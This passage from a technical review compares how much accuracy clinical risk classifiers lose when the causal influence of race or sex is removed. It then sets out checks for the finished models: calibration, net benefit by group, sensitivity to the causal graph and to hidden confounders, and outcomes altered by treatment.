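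The activation-steering study by Anderson and colleagues is closer to a causal test because it compares predictions for actual and counterfactual records. Its clinical data come from UTICalc, a tool that helps emergency doctors decide which children under two need a catheter to collect urine. Before steering, the model had an AUROC of 0.809 and an accuracy of 75.5% on the children it was trained on.

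The largest loss of accuracy on these children was 5.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.3 to 8.6), which is a large loss for removing an effect that deleting the race field would also remove. The tests on rewritten records showed no loss, but they covered only 271 children, and steering shifted their probabilities without moving any of them across the threshold. The study reports no AUROC after steering, so a loss of ranking accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The counterfactual records are also only as accurate as the language model's guesses about how race affects them.

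In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) also generate counterfactual chest X-rays, but they use them to audit finished models and don't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is corrected.

### Comparing the losses

The table summarizes the main results. The Stanford results are for a penalty weight of 1, and the table compares their counterfactual differences with those at weight 0.

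| Study | Outcome and attribute | Method | Causal constraint? | AUROC before | AUROC after | Influence of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | Long stay, race | Counterfactual penalty | Yes, within a learned causal model | 0.851 | 0.845 | Differences down over 99% |
| Pfohl and colleagues | Death, race | Counterfactual penalty | Yes, within a learned causal model | 0.893 | 0.800 | Differences down over 99% |
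| Kashyap and colleagues | Heart attack, sex | Resampling | Yes | 0.812 | 0.808 | Total effect 22.6 to 11.4 |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Heart attack, sex | Low-difference selection | No, but effects measured | 0.812 | 0.695 | Total effect 22.6 to 2.1 |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Lupus, sex | Penalty on all effects | Yes | 0.625 | 0.654 | Total effect −5.0 to −0.4 |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Diabetes, race | Penalty on all effects | Yes | 0.723 | 0.689 | Total effect 9.2 to −0.2 |
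| Kashyap and colleagues | Schizophrenia, race | Greedy selection | No, but effects measured | 0.759 | 0.758 | Total effect 13.4 to 3.5 |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Schizophrenia, race | Resampling | Yes | 0.759 | 0.732 | Total effect 13.4 to −0.2 |
| Tian and colleagues | CheXpert findings, demographic group | Image masks | No, in effect equalized odds | 0.659 | 0.650 | Causal effect not estimated |
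| Lu and Xu | Readmission, race | Synthetic patients and stable features | No | 0.606 | 0.628 | Causal effect not estimated |
| Anderson and colleagues | Urinary infection, race | Activation steering | Approximate | 0.809 | Not reported; accuracy down 5.5 points | Total effect down 15.4 |

Ranking accuracy hardly changed when researchers only stopped the model from using the attribute itself. Leaving out race and sex changed the AUROC by 0.003 or less for heart attacks, diabetes and schizophrenia, and leaving out race had a similarly small effect in the cancer models. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, states that removing direct effects often reduces accuracy only slightly while substantially reducing disparity. These results fit the claim about accuracy. The claim about disparity holds for schizophrenia, where the total effect fell by more than half, but not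 for heart attacks or diabetes, where it stayed about the same.

Bringing the total effect close to zero reduced accuracy more. The AUROC fell by 0.027 for schizophrenia, 0.034 for diabetes and 0.117 for heart attacks. The loss was larger where the baseline's indirect effect was larger (1.5, 5.9 and 15.3 points, respectively), as one would expect if the loss comes from giving up useful parts of the record. However, three diseases are too few to establish a rule.

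All of these figures are best read as upper limits on the accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair. For diabetes, a model that penalized only the spurious effect had an AUROC of 0.518, while one that penalized all three effects had 0.689. The minimum loss of accuracy can't be smaller under a stricter requirement, so much of the first model's loss came from how it was trained. A developer who gets a bad result from one method should therefore try another before concluding that a fair classifier for that disease would be too inaccurate.

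There are also reasons to expect worse results in practice. Kashyap and colleagues identified the most successful methods by their performance on the test patients, which favors methods that did well by luck. They computed confidence intervals by resampling those patients, so the intervals leave out the variation from retraining each model. Some estimated effects lie at the very edge of their intervals, which suggests that the estimator may be biased.

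The two main studies cover only two academic medical centers and one Medicaid database, and neither tested a corrected model at a hospital outside its training data. Both used past records, in which doctors had made their decisions without the model. Nobody has yet reported whether patients did better or worse when clinicians used a causally constrained classifier.

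## Checking the finished classifier

Developers who have reduced an influence of race or sex need to confirm the reduction on patients they didn't use for training or tuning. *KAISEN* points out that a test can print the same reassuring result whether the influence is gone, the test examined the wrong features, or a group was too small for the test to detect anything. Its tool for diagnosing the cause of a gap classified all 144 controlled cases correctly when it examined the right features, but it recognized none of 48 when it examined the wrong ones, and gave no warning. Developers should therefore decide what would count as failure before they look at the results.

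### Measuring every effect again

The direct, indirect and spurious effects all need new estimates with confidence intervals, including any effects the method did not target. In Kashyap and colleagues' schizophrenia model, a penalty on the direct effect of race brought that effect close to zero, but the spurious effect grew from −6.9 percentage points (interval −7.3 to −6.1) to −8.2 (−8.6 to −8.0). The intervals don't overlap, so chance differences between test patients are unlikely to explain the change.

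As in the search for a penalty weight, the whole interval should lie within a tolerance that developers chose in advance; including zero is not enough. After resampling, the direct effect in the heart attack model was 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 1.0. That interval is within a tolerance of 2 points either way, but not within a tolerance of 1.

Because these intervals leave out the variation from retraining, developers should also retrain the classifier several times with different random starting points. If the effect passes in only some runs, the method is unreliable, even if the chosen model passes.

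### Repeating the measurement after the threshold

A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in labels, as the earlier example of a 2% and a 3% risk showed. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) measure this with the margin complement, a person's label (1 or 0) minus their score. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.51 gives a margin complement of 0.49, and a score of 0.49 gives −0.49.

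In their example, a company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones, and nothing else about the applicants is known. The most accurate yes-or-no predictor then hires every man and no woman. This creates a gap of 100 percentage points, of which 2 come from the old decisions and 98 from the threshold.

A label is the score plus the margin complement, so along each route, the effect on the labels is the effect on the scores plus the effect on the margin complement. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.1 + 0.05X + 0.5W, where X is 1 for men and 0 for women, and W is an index of severity. The index is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.1 to 1.1 among men, and the hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 50%.

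| | Average predicted risk | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% | 20% |
| Men, if they had women's records | 40% | 30% |
| Men | 45% | 40% |

The direct and indirect effects are each 5 points on the risks and 10 points on the labels, so the threshold has doubled both.

A threshold can also hide an effect. If W were a yes-or-no test result, the same formula would give women risks of 10% or 60%, and men 15% or 65%. At a threshold of 50%, men and women with the same result get the same label, so the direct effect on the labels is zero. If the hospital later lowers the threshold to 12%, it will flag every man with a negative result but no woman with one. Developers should measure the effects on both probabilities and labels, at every threshold the hospital might use, and repeat the measurement whenever the threshold changes.

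How much enlargement is acceptable depends on why developers kept the pathway. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of business necessity. Under the weak version, the scores may reproduce the effect found in the recorded outcome, but the threshold may not add to it. Under the strong version, the threshold may add any amount. If a pathway has no such justification, the effect in the scores and the amount added by the threshold must both be zero. The weak version is hard to satisfy with a single cutoff, so a hospital that adopts it may need several levels of care instead of a yes-or-no decision.

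They applied the method to intensive care patients in Boston, using a model that selects the half of patients most likely to die or to stay more than ten days. This cutoff increased the influence of race along all three routes. The direct effect lowered Black patients' chance of staying in the most acute unit.

The same paper shows how to find the people who contribute most to an average effect. For each patient, the analyst calculates how much switching the attribute would change the expected result, and gives more weight to patients whose records are typical of the group in question. In the reoffending data from Broward County, most of the direct effect came from a small minority of people. A clinical team could read such patients' records to look for an explanation.

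### Calibration, missed cases and net benefit by group

A correction that halves every woman's predicted risk leaves the AUROC among women unchanged, so developers need other measures to detect the harm. For example, a hospital that refers anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% would now refer only women whose predicted risk was at least 20% before the correction.

| | Heart attacks flagged | False alarms | Net benefit |
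|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 70 of 100 | 200 of 900 | 0.048 |
| After the correction | 45 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 0.036 |

With a threshold of t, net benefit is

(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one correct flag. The loss of 0.012 is as bad as missing 12 more heart attacks per 1,000 women with no reduction in false alarms. Developers should compare each group's net benefit with that of the original model and with that of referring everybody or nobody (both zero in this example). A classifier that does worse than either policy harms that group.

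Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) check calibration in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* by fitting a curve that predicts the outcome from the model's risk score, once for all patients and once for each group. The distance between a group's curve and the overall curve shows whether the same score means a different risk in that group. They report the average signed distance, which shows whether the model underestimates or overestimates the group's risk on average, and the average absolute distance, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the signed average.

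They also measure ranking across groups, which is the probability that a patient from one group who has the outcome scores higher than a patient from another group who does not. This measure would detect the halved risks, because women who later have heart attacks would now rank below more of the healthy men.

Their study tested penalties for violating group fairness criteria, rather than causal ones, in 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. The databases covered Stanford's hospitals, a large US insurer and intensive care in Boston. Without a penalty, the model predicting readmission at Stanford had an AUROC of 0.66 among Black patients and 0.71 among White patients, but its average calibration error was less than one percentage point in every racial group. A difference in AUROC between groups therefore doesn't show that their calibration differs too.

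Penalties based on equalized odds, or only on equal true positive rates, lowered performance in nearly every group as they grew stronger, and generally worsened calibration. Demographic parity penalties had more varied results, and one raised the AUROC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. One penalty increased the violation it was supposed to reduce. Pfohl and colleagues did not measure net benefit, and they acknowledge that other ways of imposing the criteria might reduce performance less.

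There is little newer evidence. A 2024 study of diabetes models measured net benefit by ethnic group, but it compared models with and without ethnicity and did not test causal constraints. Kashyap and colleagues report a calibration score for all patients together, so a model could score well while overestimating one group's risk and underestimating another's.

Correcting a classifier's calibration does not necessarily correct its error rates. *KAISEN* compared two repairs on synthetic patients and measured the gap between groups as the larger of their differences in true positive and false positive rates. Giving each group its own threshold narrowed the gap in all 48 test runs, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. Recalibrating each group separately made the probabilities more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. A hospital that recalibrates therefore has to count missed cases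 again.

Which error matters most depends on the decision. For readmission and sepsis, *KAISEN* prioritizes missed cases, because a missed patient goes without help that could prevent serious harm, while a false alarm mostly uses up staff time. False alarms matter more for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, because they can prompt premature conversations with families about ending treatment.

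Small groups limit all of these comparisons. The precision of a missed-case rate depends on how many people in the group had the outcome, not the group's total size. If the true rate is 30%, the 95% interval extends about 20 percentage points either way with 20 cases and about 6 points with 200. Developers should calculate the smallest gap they could detect before testing. If a harmful gap could be smaller than that, they should report the result as inconclusive.

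Some change in calibration is intentional. If developers remove a direct effect present in the recorded diagnoses, predictions for the two groups must move away from the recorded rates. Developers should calculate the expected shift beforehand and treat a larger shift, or one in the opposite direction, as a failure. When the outcome is death, or another event recorded with little judgment, any underestimate large enough to change a group's care is a reason to stop.

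### Testing the estimator on a model without the attribute

If a classifier never receives sex as an input, sex has no direct effect on its predictions once the analyst includes all the inputs it does receive. Estimating that effect therefore checks the estimation method, because any result other than zero is an error. The table shows the results in percentage points for Kashyap and colleagues' models without race or sex.

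| Disease | Direct effect, model without race or sex | 95% interval | Direct effect, baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 5.8 | 1.7 to 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Lupus | −8.9 | −9.4 to −7.7 | −3.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 4.7 | 4.1 to 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.4 | −0.4 to 3.0 | 12.0 |

The estimator fails the test for three of the four diseases. The most likely reason is that the researchers left out some mediators when they estimated the effects.

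Suppose a classifier's score is W₁ + W₂, and being male raises each feature by 1. The true direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 2. An analyst who leaves out W₂ will find that men score 1 point higher than women with the same W₁, and will report a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 1, which still add up to the correct total of 2.

The researchers kept the features that best predicted the diagnosis, but a classifier may also rely on features that predict the patient's sex much better than the diagnosis. Still, leaving out such features could explain the lupus result on its own only if their influence were extreme. The estimated total effect of sex was −7.9 points and the indirect effect was +1.0, so the omitted features would have to account for more than the entire total effect.

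The threshold may also contribute, because the labels jump from 0 to 1 at the cutoff and a regression can only approximate a jump. If the regression's errors differ between men and women, they will look like a direct effect even when the analyst includes every feature.

The study does not report the comparison that would settle this, but developers could easily run it. The models for heart attacks, lupus and diabetes are logistic regressions, so their log-odds are an exact weighted sum of the inputs. A linear regression of the log-odds on sex and all those inputs must therefore give sex a coefficient of zero. If a direct effect appears when the analyst keeps only the selected features, leaving out the others causes it. If one appears when the analyst keeps all the features but replaces the log-odds with labels, the threshold or the regression causes it.

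The test also affects how far the original results can be trusted. In the baseline schizophrenia model, the estimated direct effect of race is 12.0 points, far above the 1.4 points the estimator gives when the true effect is zero. In the baseline heart attack model, the estimated direct effect of sex is 7.3 points, hardly different from the 5.8 points the estimator gives when the true effect is zero, so it is poor evidence that the model directly penalized women.

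For the predictions, developers can avoid the problem by rescoring each woman's record as a man's and averaging the changes, weighting the women so that their confounders match the whole population's. They then need the estimator only for the indirect and spurious effects. They can also test whether the estimator detects a real effect by adding 5 percentage points to every man's predicted risk. The estimated direct effect on the probabilities should rise by 5 points.

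### Changing the causal graph

A classifier can pass under one causal graph and fail under another. In the earlier example of frequent visitors to the hospital, the gap of 0.4 percentage points between men and women was entirely spurious. If being male causes frequent visits, the same 0.4 points are an indirect effect, and a limit on indirect effects now applies to them, even though the patients and predictions are identical.

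Some developers use causal discovery algorithms, which infer a graph from statistical associations, to avoid making these decisions themselves. In their heart failure study, Nagesh and colleagues compared four of these algorithms with the expert's graph, which linked 27 pairs of variables. The best algorithm found 10 of these links. The one they used for the fairness analysis found 7 and added 4 that were not in the expert's graph. With only 299 patients, an algorithm can easily miss a real link.

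The estimated direct and indirect effects of gender on death both changed sign when the algorithm's graph was used instead of the expert's. The estimates with the expert's graph were too imprecise to establish either sign, so the study does not show that changing the graph reversed a real effect.

The expert's graph is not a reliable standard either. It is based on one expert and the medical literature, and it contains loops, in which a variable indirectly causes itself. The standard formulas for these effects apply only to graphs without loops.

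A more informative test is to change one doubtful assumption at a time. Developers list the variables whose role is disputed, such as the number of visits, and repeat the analysis with each one as a confounder and then as a mediator. Two doubtful variables give four graphs. Developers use the same patients and estimator throughout so that only the graph differs. They should also calculate an interval for the difference between the estimates from two graphs, because two imprecise estimates can have opposite signs by chance. If the classifier stays within its tolerance under some defensible graphs but not others, developers should report which assumption the result depends on.

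### Bounding the influence of hidden confounders

A graph can place every recorded variable correctly and still omit a factor that nobody recorded. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

In the linear example, W = X + noise and Y = X + 2W + noise, and a regression gives a direct effect of 1. Suppose an unrecorded smoking habit affects both the record and the outcome, so that the two noise terms have a correlation ρ. The record's coefficient then includes part of smoking's influence, and the estimated direct effect is wrong. The true direct effect would be zero only if ρ were −0.71. A hidden factor that strong, and in that direction, may be implausible. But if the regression had given a direct effect of 0.1, a correlation of only −0.10 could explain all of it.

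The total effect is 3 in every case, because the hidden factor only changes how the total divides between the two routes. This factor does not bias the effects on a classifier's predictions, but it matters when developers use the effects on the outcome as targets. A factor that connects sex with the record can bias both sets of effects.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a similar test for counterfactually fair predictors. On the law school data, it works like this:

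1. Fit a causal model with no hidden confounding, and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Fit the causal model again, assuming that the residuals of college grades and exam scores have a particular correlation.
3. Use the second model to generate each student's counterfactual grades and scores, and measure how much the predictor's output changes.
4. Repeat this for every correlation up to a chosen limit, and report the largest change.

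Developers can also start from the largest change they would accept, find the weakest correlation that produces it, and ask experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible. With more than two variables, trying every combination takes too long, so the researchers use gradient descent to search for the worst case. They found that even strong confounding damaged fair predictors less than it damaged ordinary ones, with or without the protected attribute as an input. The test assumes that background factors simply add to the other influences, and it covers hidden factors only between features, not between the attribute and a feature.

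*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) covers that second case. The method allows for hidden factors that connect the attribute with the outcome, the mediators or the confounders, and calculates the highest and lowest possible values of the direct, indirect and spurious effects. A parameter Γ limits how strong the hidden factors can be, and Γ = 1 means there are none. If half the patients with the same confounder values are men, Γ = 2 allows a hidden characteristic to be up to a third more or less common among the men than in the group overall. For example, if 30% of the group smoke, 40% of the men and 20% of the women could be smokers.

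The method breaks each effect into parts that the data determine and parts that hidden factors could change, then finds the highest and lowest values the latter could take. It also trains a neural network to keep even the worst case within a limit. The main results are for a few discrete variables, so applying the method to a record of 768 continuous features would need further work.

The value of Γ is a judgment. One way to make it less arbitrary is to leave a recorded confounder, such as the number of visits, out of the analysis and find the value of Γ needed to account for it. If an unrecorded confounder of similar strength could push an effect past its tolerance, the classifier does not pass.

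Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, account for uncertainty about both the graph and hidden factors. Their algorithm finds all the graphs compatible with the data and discards those that contradict what experts know. For each remaining graph, it draws many causal models that fit the data, including their hidden factors, and calculates the effect in each. The range of results bounds the effect. In the reoffending scores, they found a positive spurious effect of being African American and a negative direct effect of being older.

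This approach avoids choosing Γ, but it requires categorical data, and the number of hidden states it must consider grows quickly with the number of variables. Pooling the graphs can also hide an important exception. If one graph in 50 produces very different results, they make up 2% of the total, and a 95% interval can exclude them all because it discards the most extreme 2.5% at each end. Developers should look at the results for each graph as well as the pooled interval.

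### Outcomes that treatment has altered

Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, but the outcomes in their records reflect the treatment patients received. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, point out that a model trained on these outcomes predicts risk under past treatment decisions. It will give low scores to the kinds of patients who did well because they were treated, and a hospital that relies on those scores may stop treating them.

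Treatment also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose that without treatment 200 women and 200 men would have a heart attack, and that a classifier flags 160 in each group, missing 20%. None of the women get preventive treatment. Doctors treat 120 of the 160 flagged men, and the treatment prevents 60 heart attacks. The records now contain 140 heart attacks among men, 100 of which the classifier flagged. The classifier therefore appears to miss 29% of men's heart attacks and 20% of women's, although it works equally well for both.

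The remedy is to evaluate the classifier against the outcome each patient would have had under a baseline treatment, usually ordinary care alone. This outcome is counterfactual in treatment, not in race or sex. Looking only at untreated patients is not enough, because doctors choose whom to treat. In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) therefore weight each untreated patient by 1 / (1 − π), where π is the probability that a patient with the same characteristics and score gets treatment. In the example, a quarter of the flagged men who would have a heart attack stayed untreated. If that holds for all flagged men, each untreated one counts four times. The 40 untreated cases then stand for 160, the 40 missed cases count once, and the missed-case rate is again 20%.

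Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust version of this estimate and recommend training the model on untreated patients too. They found that correcting a classifier to satisfy an ordinary group criterion can widen the gap in the version of that criterion that accounts for treatment. The method assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that every patient had some chance of going untreated. The second assumption fails for patients so sick that doctors always treat them. Developers have to exclude these patients and say that the result does not apply to them.

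Wastvedt and colleagues also compare groups defined by combinations of attributes, because averages over one attribute can hide a group for which the classifier performs badly. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of cases among Black women and 20% in every other group, and Black women account for a tenth of the cases among women. The rate for all women is 22%, close to the 20% for men. Reporting the largest difference between any two groups, here 20 percentage points, reveals the problem, though the estimates for small groups will be imprecise.

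### A checklist for the finished classifier

Patient populations and recording habits change, so hospitals should repeat the main checks while the classifier is in use. An automatic alarm may need adjusting at each hospital. In *KAISEN*'s simulations, an alarm's errors depended much more on the sample of patients than on the disease, and a setting that suited one sample did not work for others.

| Check | Sign of failure | What to do next |
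|---|---|---|
| Estimate all three effects on new patients | An interval extends beyond the tolerance, or an untargeted effect has grown | Retrain with limits on every effect, or collect more test patients |
| Retrain with different random starting points | Some runs pass and others fail | Change the training method before choosing a model |
| Measure effects on probabilities and on labels | The threshold enlarges an effect that developers meant to limit | Change the threshold, or use several levels of care |
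| Compare calibration by group | Predictions shift more than the removed effect explains | Recalibrate, then measure effects and error rates again |
| Count missed cases and false alarms by group, including combined groups | One group has clearly more of the error that matters most | Look for missing or less accurate inputs in that group |
| Calculate net benefit by group | A group does worse than under the original model, or than if everybody or nobody were referred | Do not use the classifier for that decision |
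| Estimate the direct effect of a model without the attribute | The estimate is not close to zero | Include all the inputs, and calculate direct effects by rescoring |
| Move doubtful variables between confounders and mediators | The classifier passes under one defensible graph and fails under another | Report both results and the assumption that separates them |
| Add hidden confounding of plausible strength | The worst case exceeds the tolerance | Measure the suspected factor, or state the result as a range |
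| Account for treatment already given | A gap appears or disappears when the outcome is risk without treatment | Retrain and evaluate against the baseline treatment |
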